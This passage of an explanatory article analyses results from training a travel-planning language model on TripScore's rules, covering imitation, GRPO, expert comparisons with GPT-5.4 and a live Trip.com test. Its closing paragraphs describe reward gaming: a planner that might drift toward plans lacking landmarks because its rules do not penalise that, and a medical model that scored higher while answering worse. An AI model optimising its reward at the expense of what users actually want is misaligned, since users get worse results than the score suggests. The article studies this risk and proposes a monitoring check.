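|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 35% | 35% | 70.1% | 78.5% |
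| After imitation | 77% | 65% | 54.9% | 61.4% |
| After training on its own best plans | 79% | 65% | 50.4% | 56.1% |
| After GRPO | 80% | 71% | 47.7% | 51.3% |

Imitation accounts for most of the gain in feasibility. GRPO added 3 percentage points on form-like requests and 6 on free-form ones, which is modest for the most complicated of the three methods. Qu and colleagues ran each method once, so differences this small could be partly due to chance.

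The experts' choices are more encouraging for rule-only training. GPT-5.4's lead shrank at every stage and had almost disappeared after GRPO, even on free-form requests, which were not in the training set and depend most on the judge's ratings. This doesn't prove that the two planners are equally good. The reported *p*-value for form-like requests (0.63) is consistent with a sample of 100 to 150 pairs, so the true rate at which experts prefer GPT-5.4 could plausibly be anywhere from about 39% to 57%.

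Qu and colleagues then tested the trained model on Trip.com's live service against the commercial model it was meant to replace. Users accepted 16.1% of 113,783 itineraries from the new model and 7.35% of 425,784 from the old one, a difference too large to be due to chance. Among plans that satisfied the user's stated constraints, acceptance also rose, from 18.9% to 32.6%, so greater feasibility probably doesn't explain the whole increase.

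This is the best evidence that a planner trained on *TripScore*'s rules can satisfy real users, who judged its plans without a rubric. It doesn't show how much GRPO contributed, because the new model had also learned from GPT-5.4's plans. Faster replies could also have increased acceptance. Qu and colleagues don't name the old model.

In VERIF's training experiments on instruction following, by contrast, removing either the code checks or the judge made the trained model worse. The difference is probably due to how much each judge measures. Most constraints in VERIF's instructions need its judge, so they go unrewarded without it. On form-like travel requests, the judge controls only about 10% of the quality range.

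The travel planner had also just learned to imitate GPT-5.4's plans, which presumably included famous sights such as a castle or a harbour, though nothing in the planner's reward encouraged including them. GRPO then had little time to change this, since one pass takes about 55 updates with 64 requests in a batch. The medical model in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* lost 20 points of appropriateness in its first 50 steps, but its reward encouraged adding material. A planner trained on *TripScore*'s rules for thousands of steps might well drift towards plans like Plan A, which lose nothing under those rules for missing the castle.

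A developer could watch for this without putting a judge in the reward. *TripScore*'s validation set has 158 requests, and rating one plan for each would take at most 374 judge calls and cost less than $2 at the Gemini prices used earlier. If the landmark rating started to fall while the reward kept rising, the developer could stop training and go back to an earlier version.
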